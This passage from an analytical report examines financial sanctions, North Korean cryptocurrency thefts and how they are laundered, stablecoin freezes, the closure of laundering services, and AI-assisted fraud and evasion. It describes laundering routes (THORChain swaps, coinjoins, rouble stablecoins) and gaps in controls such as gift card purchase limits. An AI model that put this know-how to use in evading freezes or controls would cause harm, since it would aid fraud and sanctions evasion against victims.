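Some gangs have tried harsher threats without encrypting anything. They have contacted victims' employees and customers, and some have made false emergency calls that send armed police to executives' homes.

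## What do sanctions and their evasion show?

Financial sanctions can make banks drop a customer within days, even banks that the sanctions do not name. US sanctions had this effect on North Korea in 2005. North Korea has since turned to stealing cryptocurrency, which it can hold and move without a bank. According to American authorities, its hackers took more in one theft in October 2026 than they had in any previous year. Almost half of that money was frozen, but much of the rest is in coins that no company can freeze.

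### How exclusion works

A bank in Macau that wants to send dollars abroad usually needs a correspondent account, which is an account at another bank. Most large dollar payments pass through accounts at American banks, a process called dollar clearing, so a foreign bank needs an American correspondent or another foreign bank that has one. SWIFT carries the payment instructions but not the money. A bank without SWIFT can send instructions in slower ways, but it can hardly make dollar payments at all if no correspondent will serve it.

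The US government can order American banks to close a foreign bank's accounts. It often cannot give orders to the foreign bank, but the threat of losing those accounts may be enough to make the bank drop certain customers. Suppose a bank earns $1 million a year from North Korean customers and $50 million from business that depends on dollars. If it thinks keeping the North Koreans carries more than a 2% chance of losing a year's dollar business, it should drop them, whether or not it believes they have done anything wrong.

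### Banco Delta Asia

In September 2005 the U.S. Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, a "primary money laundering concern" under Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act. The Treasury alleged that the bank had handled suspicious transfers worth millions of dollars for a North Korean front company and served a known drug trafficker. The Treasury also proposed to bar American banks from holding correspondent accounts for the bank.

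Customers withdrew $133 million, or 34% of the bank's deposits, within six days, according to letters from the bank's lawyers described by China Watch Canada (2017). The bank suspended its North Korean customers and handed control to the Macau authorities, who froze 50 North Korean accounts holding $24 million. The Heritage Foundation's *Banco Delta Asia Ruling Complicates North Korean Nuclear Deal* reports that foreign banks and companies became unwilling to deal with North Korea even when the business was legal.

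All this happened before any ban took effect. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Finalizes Rule Against Banco Delta Asia* announced the final rule in March 2007, about 18 months after the bank's customers rushed to withdraw their money.

The threat proved hard to reverse. The Washington Times (2007) reported that by then the United States had agreed to settle the dispute over the frozen money as part of a nuclear agreement. According to McGlynn, a critic of American policy, Banco Delta Asia was willing to transfer the money, but any bank that accepted it risked angering the US government. In June 2007 the money finally went through the New York Fed and Russia's central bank to a commercial bank in Russia.

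The bank's owner, Stanley Au, later petitioned the Treasury to withdraw its rule, arguing that the bank had spent almost 19 months addressing the Treasury's concerns. The Treasury kept the rule until 2020. The case shows how much a financial threat can harm a bank and its innocent customers before a court tests the accusation.

The freeze gave the United States something to offer in negotiations, but it did not stop North Korea's weapons programme. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006, more than a year after losing access to the accounts.

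### From bank accounts to stolen cryptocurrency

North Korea began using cryptocurrency as early as 2016, according to *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a RUSI report on how sanctioned states pay for weapons programmes. The country later laundered bitcoin ransoms from WannaCry, a 2017 attack that hit more than 200,000 computers, and then began robbing cryptocurrency businesses. Hackers who rob such businesses do not need a bank to carry out the theft, unlike the Bangladesh Bank thieves, whom American authorities also link to North Korea.

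North Korean hackers stole at least $2.02 billion in 2025, 51% more than the year before, according to Chainalysis figures in Payment Expert's *North Korea-linked hackers stole $2bn in crypto in 2025* (2025). Most of it came from the exchange Bybit, which lost about $1.5 billion in February ($1.4 billion according to Fortune, 2025).

North Korean hackers had stolen $7.4 billion in crypto in 2026 by 30 October, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*. The theft from Binance the day before accounted for $6.36 billion (86%) of this. Another $351.6 million disappeared from the exchange Bitget in September (Reddy, 2026, *North Korean cybercriminals linked to $352M heist from crypto exchange Bitget*). Without the Binance theft, the hackers would have taken only about $1 billion in ten months, a slower pace than in 2025. Annual totals therefore depend more on whether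 the hackers managed one enormous theft than on any steady trend.

Long-run totals are also uncertain. The TRM Labs figures imply that North Korea stole $5.4 billion from 2017 to 2025, whereas Chainalysis had counted $6.75 billion by the end of 2025.

### How quickly can North Korea use the money?

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported that the thieves had changed 83% of the stolen money into bitcoin within eleven days of the theft, mostly through THORChain, a network of computers that swaps one cryptocurrency for another. He also reported that after two months, investigators had frozen only about 4% of the money and lost track of about 28%.

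The Binance thieves have moved more slowly. EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) reports the tracing company Elliptic's finding that, nine days after the theft, they had turned about $175 million into bitcoin. Reuters' *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026) reports that, after four weeks, more than $600 million had passed through THORChain, though that total may include some money twice.

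That is about $21 million a day, compared with roughly $110 million a day after the Bybit theft. If THORChain were the only route, the thieves would need about 170 days to move the unfrozen $3.6 billion. They may be struggling to find services that can handle so much money, or waiting for investigators to lose interest.

Launderers who change stolen ether into bitcoin still need someone to buy the bitcoin before they can finish cashing out. Chainalysis has found that North Korea's launderers typically take about 45 days to launder the proceeds of a large theft. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea Steals Over $2bn in Crypto in 2025* (2025) reports that they rely on Chinese-language services more than other criminals do. RUSI's *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026) explains that the money can also move through organized crime networks, human intermediaries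 and cash.

The thieves may get paid long before that process ends. A researcher quoted in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) said the group blamed for the theft usually sells stolen funds to Chinese launderers immediately, for a lump sum or a percentage. If so, a later freeze costs the launderers money, and North Korea loses only if the launderers pay less for the next stolen funds. The price launderers pay would therefore be a better measure of how well the controls work than the amount frozen.

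Two days after the Binance theft, the FBI published the thieves' addresses and asked cryptocurrency services, including the people who run THORChain's computers, to block them. THORChain's co-founder, Chad Barraford, replied that criminals would go elsewhere if it closed. But North Korea's launderers used THORChain after both thefts, 20 months apart, which suggests that few alternatives suit them as well, though they may not have looked hard for one while THORChain remained open.

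The launderers have also used coinjoins, a type of bitcoin mixer. By 22 November they had sent $149 million in bitcoin into coinjoins, according to Elliptic's figures in Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). Reiner (2026) reported in *Binance hack* that almost all of the mixing went through one coordinator, which refused to block the money. Users may therefore depend on one operator even when a service looks decentralized.

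### Freezing stablecoins

Issuers froze far more of the Binance money because so much of it was in stablecoins. An issuer can block an address on its own initiative, at the request of the police or under a court order. In the United States, the GENIUS Act of 2025 requires issuers to be technically able to carry out lawful orders to do so. Issuers can freeze stablecoins regardless of who holds them, so they could also freeze an AI agent's stablecoins.

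Tether, the largest issuer, froze $971 million of its coins 37 minutes after the main theft, according to TRM Labs data in Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Circle froze another $823 million three minutes later. The thieves had more than half an hour to exchange these coins for something safer, but they still held $1.8 billion of them. They may have been slow, or unable to find enough buyers.

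The security council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, used its emergency powers to move stolen assets out of the thieves' control without their private key. Elliptic estimates that this move and freezes by Tether and Circle stopped about 44% of the money, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026).

| Where the Binance money was in late November 2026 | Amount | Share |
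|---|---|---|
| Frozen | $2.85 billion | 44% |
| Still in wallets linked to the theft | $2.35 billion | 37% |
| Remainder | About $1.23 billion | 19% |

The amounts come from Elliptic, which put the whole theft at $6.43 billion. Bitcoin and ordinary ether have no issuer that can freeze them, so a thief who exchanges stablecoins for them before the issuer acts can avoid a freeze. The frozen share was about 11 times higher than after the Bybit theft mainly because Bybit's thieves took almost only ether and closely related tokens, so the difference does not show that the authorities became 11 times better at stopping thieves.

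A freeze keeps the money from the thief but does not return it to the victim. By 12 November the US Justice Department had court authority to seize or restrain $1.2 billion. The Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) explained that a judge would normally then decide who has a valid claim to it. Binance told CBS News that it had begun recovering assets (*How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole*, 2026), but three weeks later it had not confirmed how much.

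Tether said in February 2026 that it had frozen about $4.2 billion of its coins over suspected links to crime. People under sanctions still use Tether's coins. Arnold describes an Iranian maker of navigation equipment for military drones that used them to avoid ordinary payment companies. A coin that is easy to spend may be worth some risk of a freeze, especially to someone who holds it only briefly.

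### Closing shared laundering services

Two large laundering services, Garantex and Huione Guarantee, stopped operating within months of each other in 2025, and customers of both soon had alternatives. A service with many customers can therefore look like more of a chokepoint than it is.

| Service | Action | Volume before | Volume afterwards | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garantex, a Russian exchange | US sanctions in April 2022, then seizure of its websites and servers in March 2025 | At least $96 billion from 2019 to 2025 | Billions of dollars through its successor, Grinex, by August 2025 | Weeks to open a replacement |
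| Huione Guarantee, a Cambodian-linked marketplace | Telegram closed its channels in May 2025 | About $27 billion over its lifetime | Tudou Guarantee reached a similar daily volume | About a month |

Garantex kept operating for almost three years after the United States sanctioned it. The police seizure did more damage than the sanctions had, and Tether froze about $28 million held there. The US Treasury later said that Garantex had moved its customers' deposits to Grinex, an exchange that Garantex employees had created. Grinex offered a new stablecoin, A7A5, to customers who had lost money.

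A7A5 is tied to the Russian rouble. A company in Kyrgyzstan issues it, and a sanctioned Russian bank holds the deposits behind it, so an American request to freeze it is unlikely to succeed. Chainalysis counted more than $51 billion in A7A5 transfers by July 2025, about six months after its launch. Garantex had averaged about $1.4 billion a month, so A7A5's monthly volume appears several times larger, but the same coins can change hands repeatedly and inflate the total.

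Most A7A5 trading took place on weekdays, which suggested to Chainalysis that businesses were using it. But few foreign suppliers want to be paid in a rouble token. Elliptic found that users often exchanged A7A5 for Tether's dollar coin, so their funds could still be frozen, though the risk lasted for less time than if they had held the dollar coin throughout. The United States sanctioned Grinex and the companies behind A7A5 in August 2025.

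Huione Guarantee hosted merchants who sold money laundering, stolen data and other services to scammers. On 1 May 2025 the US Treasury proposed a rule against the marketplace's parent, Huione Group, under Section 311, the power it had used against Banco Delta Asia. It said the group had laundered at least $4 billion in illicit money since 2021, including $37 million from North Korean thefts. Telegram closed the marketplace's channels less than two weeks later, before the rule became final in October.

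Many of the merchants moved to Tudou Guarantee, in which Huione already owned a stake. Tudou wound down most of its operations in January 2026, after about $12 billion in transactions, according to Elliptic. A marketplace like this mainly introduces buyers and sellers and holds deposits while a deal goes through. Merchants who already know one another can replace those services much faster than a shop that advertises through spam can find a new bank.

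Transaction totals may also understate the effect of the closures, because they do not record the deposits customers lost, the fees new services charged or the number of customers who gave up. Those figures would show whether the closures made laundering harder even though the volume recovered.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash was a mixer that ran as a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, with no company for the authorities to close. Its developers had given up the power to change the main programs, so these would keep running even if the developers or a court wanted them stopped.

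The US Treasury sanctioned the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash in August 2022, stating that it had been used to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The $7 billion figure was close to the total of all deposits, many of which were lawful. Chainalysis found that deposits fell by 68% over the next 30 days. The mixer's programs kept running, but its main website went offline and many lawful users stayed away. Researchers at the New York Fed later found that the sanctions had a lasting effect on use, although activity partly recovered.

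In November 2024, an American appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The law let it block the property of foreign people and organizations, but the court held that programs nobody could own or control were not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

The decision still allowed the authorities to prosecute people. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. Prosecution may discourage others from building such software, but it cannot stop a program that already runs without its developers.

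### Do anti-money-laundering rules work?

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (2011) that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009. It also estimated that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the money laundered through the financial system, probably about 0.2%. Ronald Pol estimated in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that anti-money laundering rules deprive criminals of less than 0.1% of their money and that compliance costs more than 100 times what authorities recover.

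These percentages are rough because nobody can count criminal income directly. But even if the true total were half the UN estimate, the share seized would rise only from 0.2% to 0.4%, so the conclusion that authorities recover very little is much more reliable than any exact figure.

Seizures may not be the right test of anti-money-laundering rules. The gangs that collected ransoms in vouchers lost about half their income when they cashed the vouchers in, although police seized almost none of it. If the rules forced criminals to pay launderers even 5% of $1.6 trillion, that would cost them $80 billion a year, 25 times the $3.2 billion seized at a rate of 0.2%. The rules may also deter some people from crime, and bank records help the police make arrests.

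People can easily use this argument to excuse a policy that does not work. Criminals would pay something to hide their money even without these rules, and what they pay launderers stays in criminal hands. The hypothetical $80 billion is therefore not a saving for society. If Pol's estimates are right, compliance costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so the rules would have to prevent a great deal of crime to justify the expense. A fair test would compare launderers' fees, crime rates and compliance costs before and after a change in the rules, but a good comparison is hard to find because nearly every country has adopted similar rules.

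The 44% frozen after the Binance theft is consistent with these estimates. Anyone could see which addresses had received the stolen coins, whereas money from drug sales often looks like any other cash income. Freezing money is also only a step toward recovering it.

### How sanctions evaders use AI

Arnold separates AI that helps with one task from AI that runs a whole evasion scheme. He expects governments and companies to face a shift from the first to the second within three to five years. The evidence so far is mostly about individual tasks, particularly impersonation.

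| Use of AI | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Inventing job applicants, writing their applications and disguising faces in live interviews | Observed among North Korean IT workers |
| Creating videos of well-known cryptocurrency figures for fake meetings | Observed in some North Korean thefts |
| Choosing which cryptocurrency companies to attack | Suspected by researchers from the hackers' methods |
| Deciding how to launder the Binance money | Elliptic found no evidence that AI agents did this |
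| Adapting a mixing service to avoid tracing, or running networks of shell companies | Forecast |

The IT workers take remote jobs under false identities and can each earn up to $300,000 a year for North Korea, according to American guidance that Arnold cites. They also need people abroad, and one American went to prison after helping such workers get jobs at 309 US companies. AI can help a worker pass an interview, but these workers still recruited an accomplice to give them a presence in the United States.

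Greig reports that the fake video meetings were part of a campaign called FaceStealer, in which hackers stole more than $400 million in 18 months. The hackers used AI videos in only some of the attacks and often played recordings of real people they had already robbed, so the $400 million doesn't measure how much AI added.

The evidence that AI helps choose victims is weaker still. Researchers inferred this use of AI from the hackers' recent techniques, according to EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026). Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) reported that the laundering after the Binance theft involved about 12,000 wallets and more than 40,000 transactions. That volume suggests automation, but ordinary software can send thousands of payments without AI.

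The forecasts go much further. Arnold describes agents that could manage shell companies, move cryptocurrency and keep operating after police arrest their human operators. The Atlantic Council's *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems* describes a hypothetical ransomware attack timed to coincide with bets against the shares of regional banks. Neither documents a case of agents running a whole scheme. Arnold quotes the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international anti-money-laundering standards, as finding the evidence "too nascent to draw conclusions".

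His most convincing argument is that AI could produce more shell companies with fewer paperwork errors, which would give investigators fewer leads. People now have to register these companies and keep their records consistent, and they make mistakes. Errors in one ship's registration led UN investigators to evasion networks they had not known about.

Banks can use AI too. In an experiment by the Bank for International Settlements, an organization owned by central banks, AI improved the detection of previously unseen criminal behaviour by 26%. But privacy laws often stop banks from combining customer data across borders, while evaders can train their systems on leaked records. If forged documents become too good for banks to detect, banks may also turn away honest customers from the evaders' country, as many did after Banco Delta Asia.

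## Does AI help criminals more with the attack or with the money?

AI has so far helped criminals more with deceiving people than with collecting or moving the proceeds. That does little for a thief who already has more stolen passwords than he can use, but it could greatly help a fraudster whose victims send the money themselves. Such frauds make up most of the losses Americans report to the FBI and nearly half of British payment fraud.

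### What AI has changed at each stage

According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the FBI has found scammers using AI to generate fake social media profiles, clone voices, forge identity documents and make videos of public figures or victims' relatives. Most of these help a fraudster win someone's trust. Only the forged documents directly help with cash-out, because a criminal can use them to open a bank account.

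| Stage | What the evidence shows | What is still uncertain or predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Finding victims | Scammers make contact through AI-generated profiles | Whether AI picks better targets, as researchers suspect of North Korean hackers |
| Writing and speaking to them | Criminals use cloned voices and fake videos, and AI is highly persuasive in experiments | How much more money victims send as a result |
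| Breaking in | Access to company networks has become cheaper, and one security company partly credits AI | How much of the fall in price AI caused |
| Negotiating | AI persuades people well by text | Whether it can extract larger ransoms |
| Opening accounts | Criminals use deepfakes and forged documents | How often these get past the checks |
| Recruiting mules | Recruitment depends on persuasion, which AI does well | Whether AI has made mules easier to find |
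| Moving the proceeds | Launderers send thousands of payments, which ordinary software can do | Whether AI agents can run a laundering operation |

The gap between AI's ability to break into computers and its recorded use in fraud is probably wider than the table suggests. Axios' *AI's threat to your money* reports that Anthropic at first released its Mythos model only under tight controls because it believed the model could cripple parts of the internet, including large financial institutions. But a criminal who breaks into a bank with such a model still needs somewhere to send the money, as the Bangladesh Bank thieves did.

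### How persuasive is AI?

The best measurement of whether AI can persuade people to give up money comes from a charity appeal. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some chatted by text with an AI model and others with one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the same charity for years. A third group chatted about something unrelated.

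Compared with that third group, the AI model raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers raised it by 7p.

Fraudsters also have to persuade strangers to give them money, often by text. In related experiments on political opinions, AI models seemed to have an advantage because they supplied more information. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while champion debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, they did no better than debaters who had practised against AI.

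In those experiments, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were almost no more likely to suspect a persuader who made more false claims. A fraudster using AI may therefore lose very little by lying.

The donation experiment still does not measure how much AI adds to fraud. Participants were giving away a £1 bonus, not their savings, the charity was real and well known, and no bank or relative warned them against it. The researchers also provided the means of payment, so the experiment did not test whether AI helps criminals cash out. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect any effect on a new decision to donate. A romance fraudster needs a victim's trust to last for weeks or months, but can keep the conversation going throughout.

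AI's persuasiveness might also help extortionists, but US figures do not yet show victims paying more. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), based on reports to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, recorded 3% more extortion complaints than in 2024 but 14% lower losses. Most of these complaints appear to concern sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish sexual images, so they reveal little about ransom negotiations with companies.

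### What happens if AI also beats identity checks?

If AI makes only the attack cheaper, attempts should rise faster than income, and criminals should have to pay more for the same money mules and accounts. If AI also gets criminals past identity checks, they can open more accounts, which eases the payment bottleneck.

A small change in the share of fraudulent applications that banks catch could have a large effect on how much money criminals can cash out. Suppose a gang applies for 1,000 bank accounts a month in false names, and the banks reject all but 10. If each account can pass on $5,000 before the bank freezes it, the gang can cash out $50,000 a month. Now suppose better forgeries get 30 applications through. The rejection rate falls only from 99% to 97%, but the gang can cash out $150,000 a month.

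The share of fake applications that succeed is therefore much more informative than the number of deepfakes banks detect, but it is hard to find. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud-detection software, wrote the foreword to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the British banking industry's yearly count of fraud. They say criminals use deepfakes and invented identities to get past checks when opening accounts, but give no figure for how often this works. Even a precise figure from a vendor could mislead, because its customers may face more fraud than other banks and it profits from banks' concern about fraud.

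British banks' data show no surge in criminals using stolen or fake documents to open card accounts in someone else's name. The banks recorded 21,141 such cases in 2025, 13% fewer than in 2024, and losses from them fell by 17% to £16.1 million. Both numbers would probably have risen if AI forgeries were defeating checks on a large scale. But the data cover only card accounts that led to a loss, so they may miss mule accounts that receive money stolen from other banks' customers.

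AI could also ease the payment bottleneck without forgery, by persuading real people to lend their accounts to criminals. Recruiters of these money mules are short of people who will believe their story, and an AI model that is good at persuading victims would presumably be good at persuading mules too. This is still a prediction, but in one respect it is more worrying than better forgeries, because a real customer with real documents passes identity checks.

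One American case shows how valuable such a person can be. In March 2025 an elderly home buyer in Missouri received a fraudulent email and sent over $1.3 million to what seemed to be a title company's account. The account's owner was also a scam victim, and the fraudsters had told them to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The FBI had the account frozen. A month later, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account, and the office's bank could recall the money because of the earlier freeze.

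The gang may not have known about the freeze, but its use of one account for both thefts suggests that accounts able to receive millions are hard to replace. Other criminals seem to have more accounts available. The FBI has seen thieves who take over a bank account send 50 or more transfers at once to different accounts at several banks.

### More thefts, smaller hauls

British fraud figures are a rough test of the prediction that thefts will grow faster than income. The criminal moves the money in card fraud and remote banking fraud, while in authorized push payment fraud the victim is deceived into sending it.

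| Type of fraud in Britain | Change in cases, 2024–25 | Change in losses | Average loss, 2024 | Average loss, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online and telephone purchases with stolen cards | +13% | +3% | £146 | £132 |
| Theft through online, mobile or telephone banking | +11% | −27% | £4,247 | £2,773 |
| All authorized push payments | +7% | +19% | £2,091 | £2,324 |
| Investment scams, included in the row above | +26% | +40% | £13,388 | £14,873 |

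When criminals had to move the money themselves, they succeeded more often but took less each time. Both the number of cases and the average loss rose when victims sent the money. We would expect this if access is getting easier but banks still limit how much a thief can take out.

The figures do not show that AI caused the pattern. Average losses from remote card purchases have been falling for a decade, partly because banks ask customers for one-time passcodes. UK Finance attributes much of the recent rise in cases to criminals who trick people into revealing those codes. Many of the investment scams that banks recorded in 2025 began at least a year earlier.

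BioCatch's data from nine British financial institutions fit the same explanation. Scam attempts rose by 62% in 2025, while reported mule activity rose by 16%, much closer to the 19% rise in authorized push payment losses. A shortage of mules could explain why losses grew so much more slowly than attempts, but so could better warnings, more cautious victims or more clumsy scams that were unlikely to work. The figures also come from a vendor, and the number of mules reported depends partly on how hard banks look for them.

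### How much fraud does the FBI link to AI?

Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. The FBI also counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million, which is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The average loss in these cases was almost $40,000, compared with $20,699 for all complaints.

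AI did not necessarily double the amount each victim lost, because investment scams, which tend to cause large losses whatever tools criminals use, accounted for $632 million of the AI-linked losses, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. Another $30 million came from business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a supplier or manager to redirect a company's payment. That is only 1% of the $3 billion lost to this type of fraud.

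The true share is probably higher, because the FBI counts a case as AI-related only if the complaint mentions AI, and victims can't tell whether AI wrote a fluent message. The count might also include some cases where AI made no difference, such as a fake investment in an AI company. The $893 million is best read as the amount lost in frauds where victims noticed or suspected AI.

Older people's share of losses was about the same in AI-linked complaints as in all complaints. Americans aged 60 and over lost $352 million, or 39% of the AI-linked total, according to AARP, an organization for older Americans. They lost 37% of the total for all complaints.

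### When the victim sends the money

Authorized push payments are the hardest case for payment controls because the victim, not the fraudster, sends the money. The payment comes from the victim's usual device, and if the bank calls to check, the victim confirms that it is genuine. The fraudster still needs an account to receive the money, and a mule if the account belongs to someone else.

Cryptocurrency can remove even the need for a mule, because victims can buy bitcoin and send it to the fraudster themselves. Cryptocurrency featured in 72% of the investment frauds reported to the FBI, according to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*. Fake cryptocurrency investments alone cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, more than any other type of fraud. The criminals still have to cash out, but they can do so later, in bulk and in another country.

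The limit on these scams may be the labour of talking to victims. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia run many of them from compounds where trafficked people are forced to work, and the groups would have little reason to hold so many workers if a few could handle all the conversations. If AI took over this work, the groups could deceive many more people and collect money from most of them, so their income from this kind of fraud would probably rise.

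### Britain makes banks pay

Since October 2024, British banks and payment companies have had to refund most victims of authorized push payment fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank normally pays within five business days and recovers half from the firm that received the money. The rule covers individuals, charities and very small businesses, but not payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or most transfers between a customer's own accounts. Seers reported for Reuters that Britain was still the only country with such a requirement in June 2026.

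Most large banks already refunded many victims under a voluntary code, so the new rule most affected the firms that received stolen money, which had usually paid nothing. A firm whose customer receives £10,000 from a scam may now owe £5,000. If an ordinary account earns the firm £50 a year, that payment equals a year's earnings from 100 accounts. The firm therefore has a strong reason to find mules before they receive anything.

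Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned, compared the period from April to December 2023 with the rule's first year. It found that losses on domestic transfers fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, after seasonal adjustment.

| Measure | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scam losses per £1 million of transfers | £181 | £116 |
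| Scam payments per month | About 39,600 | About 34,700 |
| Share of losses that firms refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Annual losses on payments abroad | £21 million (2023) | £60 million (2025) |
| Annual losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges | £59 million (2023) | £153 million (2025) |

UK Finance's figures seem to contradict this, since they show losses rising by 19% in 2025. UK Finance dates each scam by the date the bank closed the claim, while Frontier Economics used the date of the payment. Victims of investment scams can take 18 months to report them, so many of the claims banks closed in 2025 were for payments made before the rule.

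This explains only part of the difference. Excluding investment scams, UK Finance's total was £352 million in 2023, £326 million in 2024 and £355 million in 2025. That total includes business customers and payments abroad, which the rule does not cover, and Frontier Economics found that the two datasets broadly agree when they cover the same payments. But it is hard to see a lasting fall in authorized push payment fraud as a whole.

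It is also hard to know how much of the fall in losses on domestic transfers the rule caused. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Losses in the first half of 2024 were already 18% lower than a year earlier, according to Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR*. Firms may have been preparing for the rule, which the regulator had finalized in December 2023, or losses may have been falling for other reasons.

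The best evidence that the rule worked is that the firms with the most to lose improved the most. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. Some of this would probably have happened without the rule, because firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to have more typical ones in the next. But several firms told the evaluators that the rule had prompted them to act. One said its chief executive had led a review of its controls, after which it began holding risky payments and checking incoming ones more closely.

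Some fraud seems to have moved to routes the rule does not cover. Losses on payments abroad were stable from 2020 to 2023, then almost tripled in two years. If the rule caused all of that £39 million increase, the increase cancelled out more than half of the £73 million reduction. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, but they were already growing in 2023, so the rule is less likely to be the cause.

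Refunds by themselves do not take money away from criminals. Victims' banks recovered only 16% of the value of eligible claims from the accounts that received the money. Banks and payment companies funded the rest of the refunds, and also spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year on preventing fraud and handling claims. After counting the extra fraud abroad and the likely fall in scams that victims had not yet reported, Frontier Economics put the net benefit at between −£4 million and £8 million a year. This estimate excludes the distress the rule spared people and any growth in fraud it prevented.

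### Careless customers and blocked payments

There is little sign so far that people take less care when they expect a refund, as banks had objected they would. According to the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026), firms refunded 88% of eligible losses in the first 18 months and rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. They rejected claims worth 0.5% of the total after finding that the customer had invented the scam.

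Low rejection rates are weak evidence, however, because firms told Frontier Economics that carelessness was difficult to prove, and a few suspected that some claims they could not reject were invented. A better reason to doubt that the rule has made people careless is that only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about it, so most could not have been relying on a refund. The problem could still appear as awareness grows.

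The other objection is that banks will delay or refuse honest payments. This is hard to avoid because scams are rare. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is a scam, and a bank's system catches 80% of scams while wrongly stopping one honest payment in 1,000. Out of a million payments, it would stop 80 scams and about 1,000 honest payments, or more than 12 honest payments for every scam.

Frontier Economics found that firms had added obstacles, mostly to payments involving cryptocurrency, foreign accounts, suspected money mules or vulnerable customers. It found no sign of serious harm to the public, and the use of instant transfers kept growing. But total use would hardly change if banks repeatedly blocked a small group of honest customers, such as people who often send money abroad. Judging that harm would require knowing how many legitimate payments firms stop and how long they hold them.

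### Name checks and delays

When a British customer sets up a new payment, the bank compares the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account. The largest banks introduced this check in 2020. It works well against fraudsters who impersonate someone the victim means to pay, such as a solicitor or an employer. These scams made up over half of authorized push payment losses in 2020 and less than a quarter in 2025.

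The check should also limit what criminals can gain from cloned voices. Even if an employee believes that a caller is the company's chief executive, the bank will still report that the account belongs to someone else. British losses from fraudsters posing as chief executives were only £5.6 million in 2025, the lowest since 2021, though voice cloning had become easy by then.

Name checks don't stop fraud when the victim intends to pay the fraudster. Someone deceived by a fake investment company, online shop or romantic partner will enter the right name, and the check will confirm it. Losses from these scams rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million. A second proof of identity before a large payment, which a payments executive recommended to Axios, has the same weakness because the deceived customer is the account holder.

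Delaying an unusual transfer gives people time to discover a fraud while the bank can still stop the payment. In 2025, the FBI asked banks to freeze transfers in 3,900 cases, and the banks held $679 million, or 58% of the money at stake. But that $679 million equals only about 3% of all the losses reported to the FBI that year. Most victims report too late for a freeze, pay in a way that banks cannot reverse, or lose too little to get this help.

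Delaying a payment achieves little if the victim still believes the scammer when the delay ends, so someone has to use the time to change the victim's mind. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were sending money to fake cryptocurrency investments, and 78% of them did not know they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that its warnings saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each. In Britain, bank staff who suspect a scam can call the police to the branch, and UK Finance credits this practice with saving £58.8 million in 2025. A warning can help even after the victim has started paying, since victims of romance scams make almost ten payments on average.

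### Gift cards and cryptocurrency kiosks

Some fraudsters avoid bank transfers by telling victims to buy gift cards and read out the numbers. They can then exchange the cards for cash, cryptocurrency or stolen data, much as ransomware gangs once sold vouchers.

American law gives victims of gift card fraud very little protection. McKenzie explains in *The gift card accountability sink* that the rules requiring banks to refund fraudulent debit card payments do not cover gift cards. The shop that sold the card usually did not issue it and cannot look up where the money went. The company that manages the cards has no legal duty to investigate or give a refund. Because no company is liable for the loss, none has the incentive to prevent fraud that Britain has given its banks.

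US limits on gift card sales are loose. Anti-money-laundering rules exempt shops that sell cards worth less than $2,000 each for use at a particular retailer, unless one person buys more than $10,000 of cards in a day. Someone who buys 21 $500 cards in three purchases exceeds that limit, but a shop that does not record customers' names may never notice. McKenzie says fraudsters learn which shops do not keep track and send victims there. A lower limit would therefore help only if most shops enforced it, and it would inconvenience people without bank accounts who rely on the cards to pay online.

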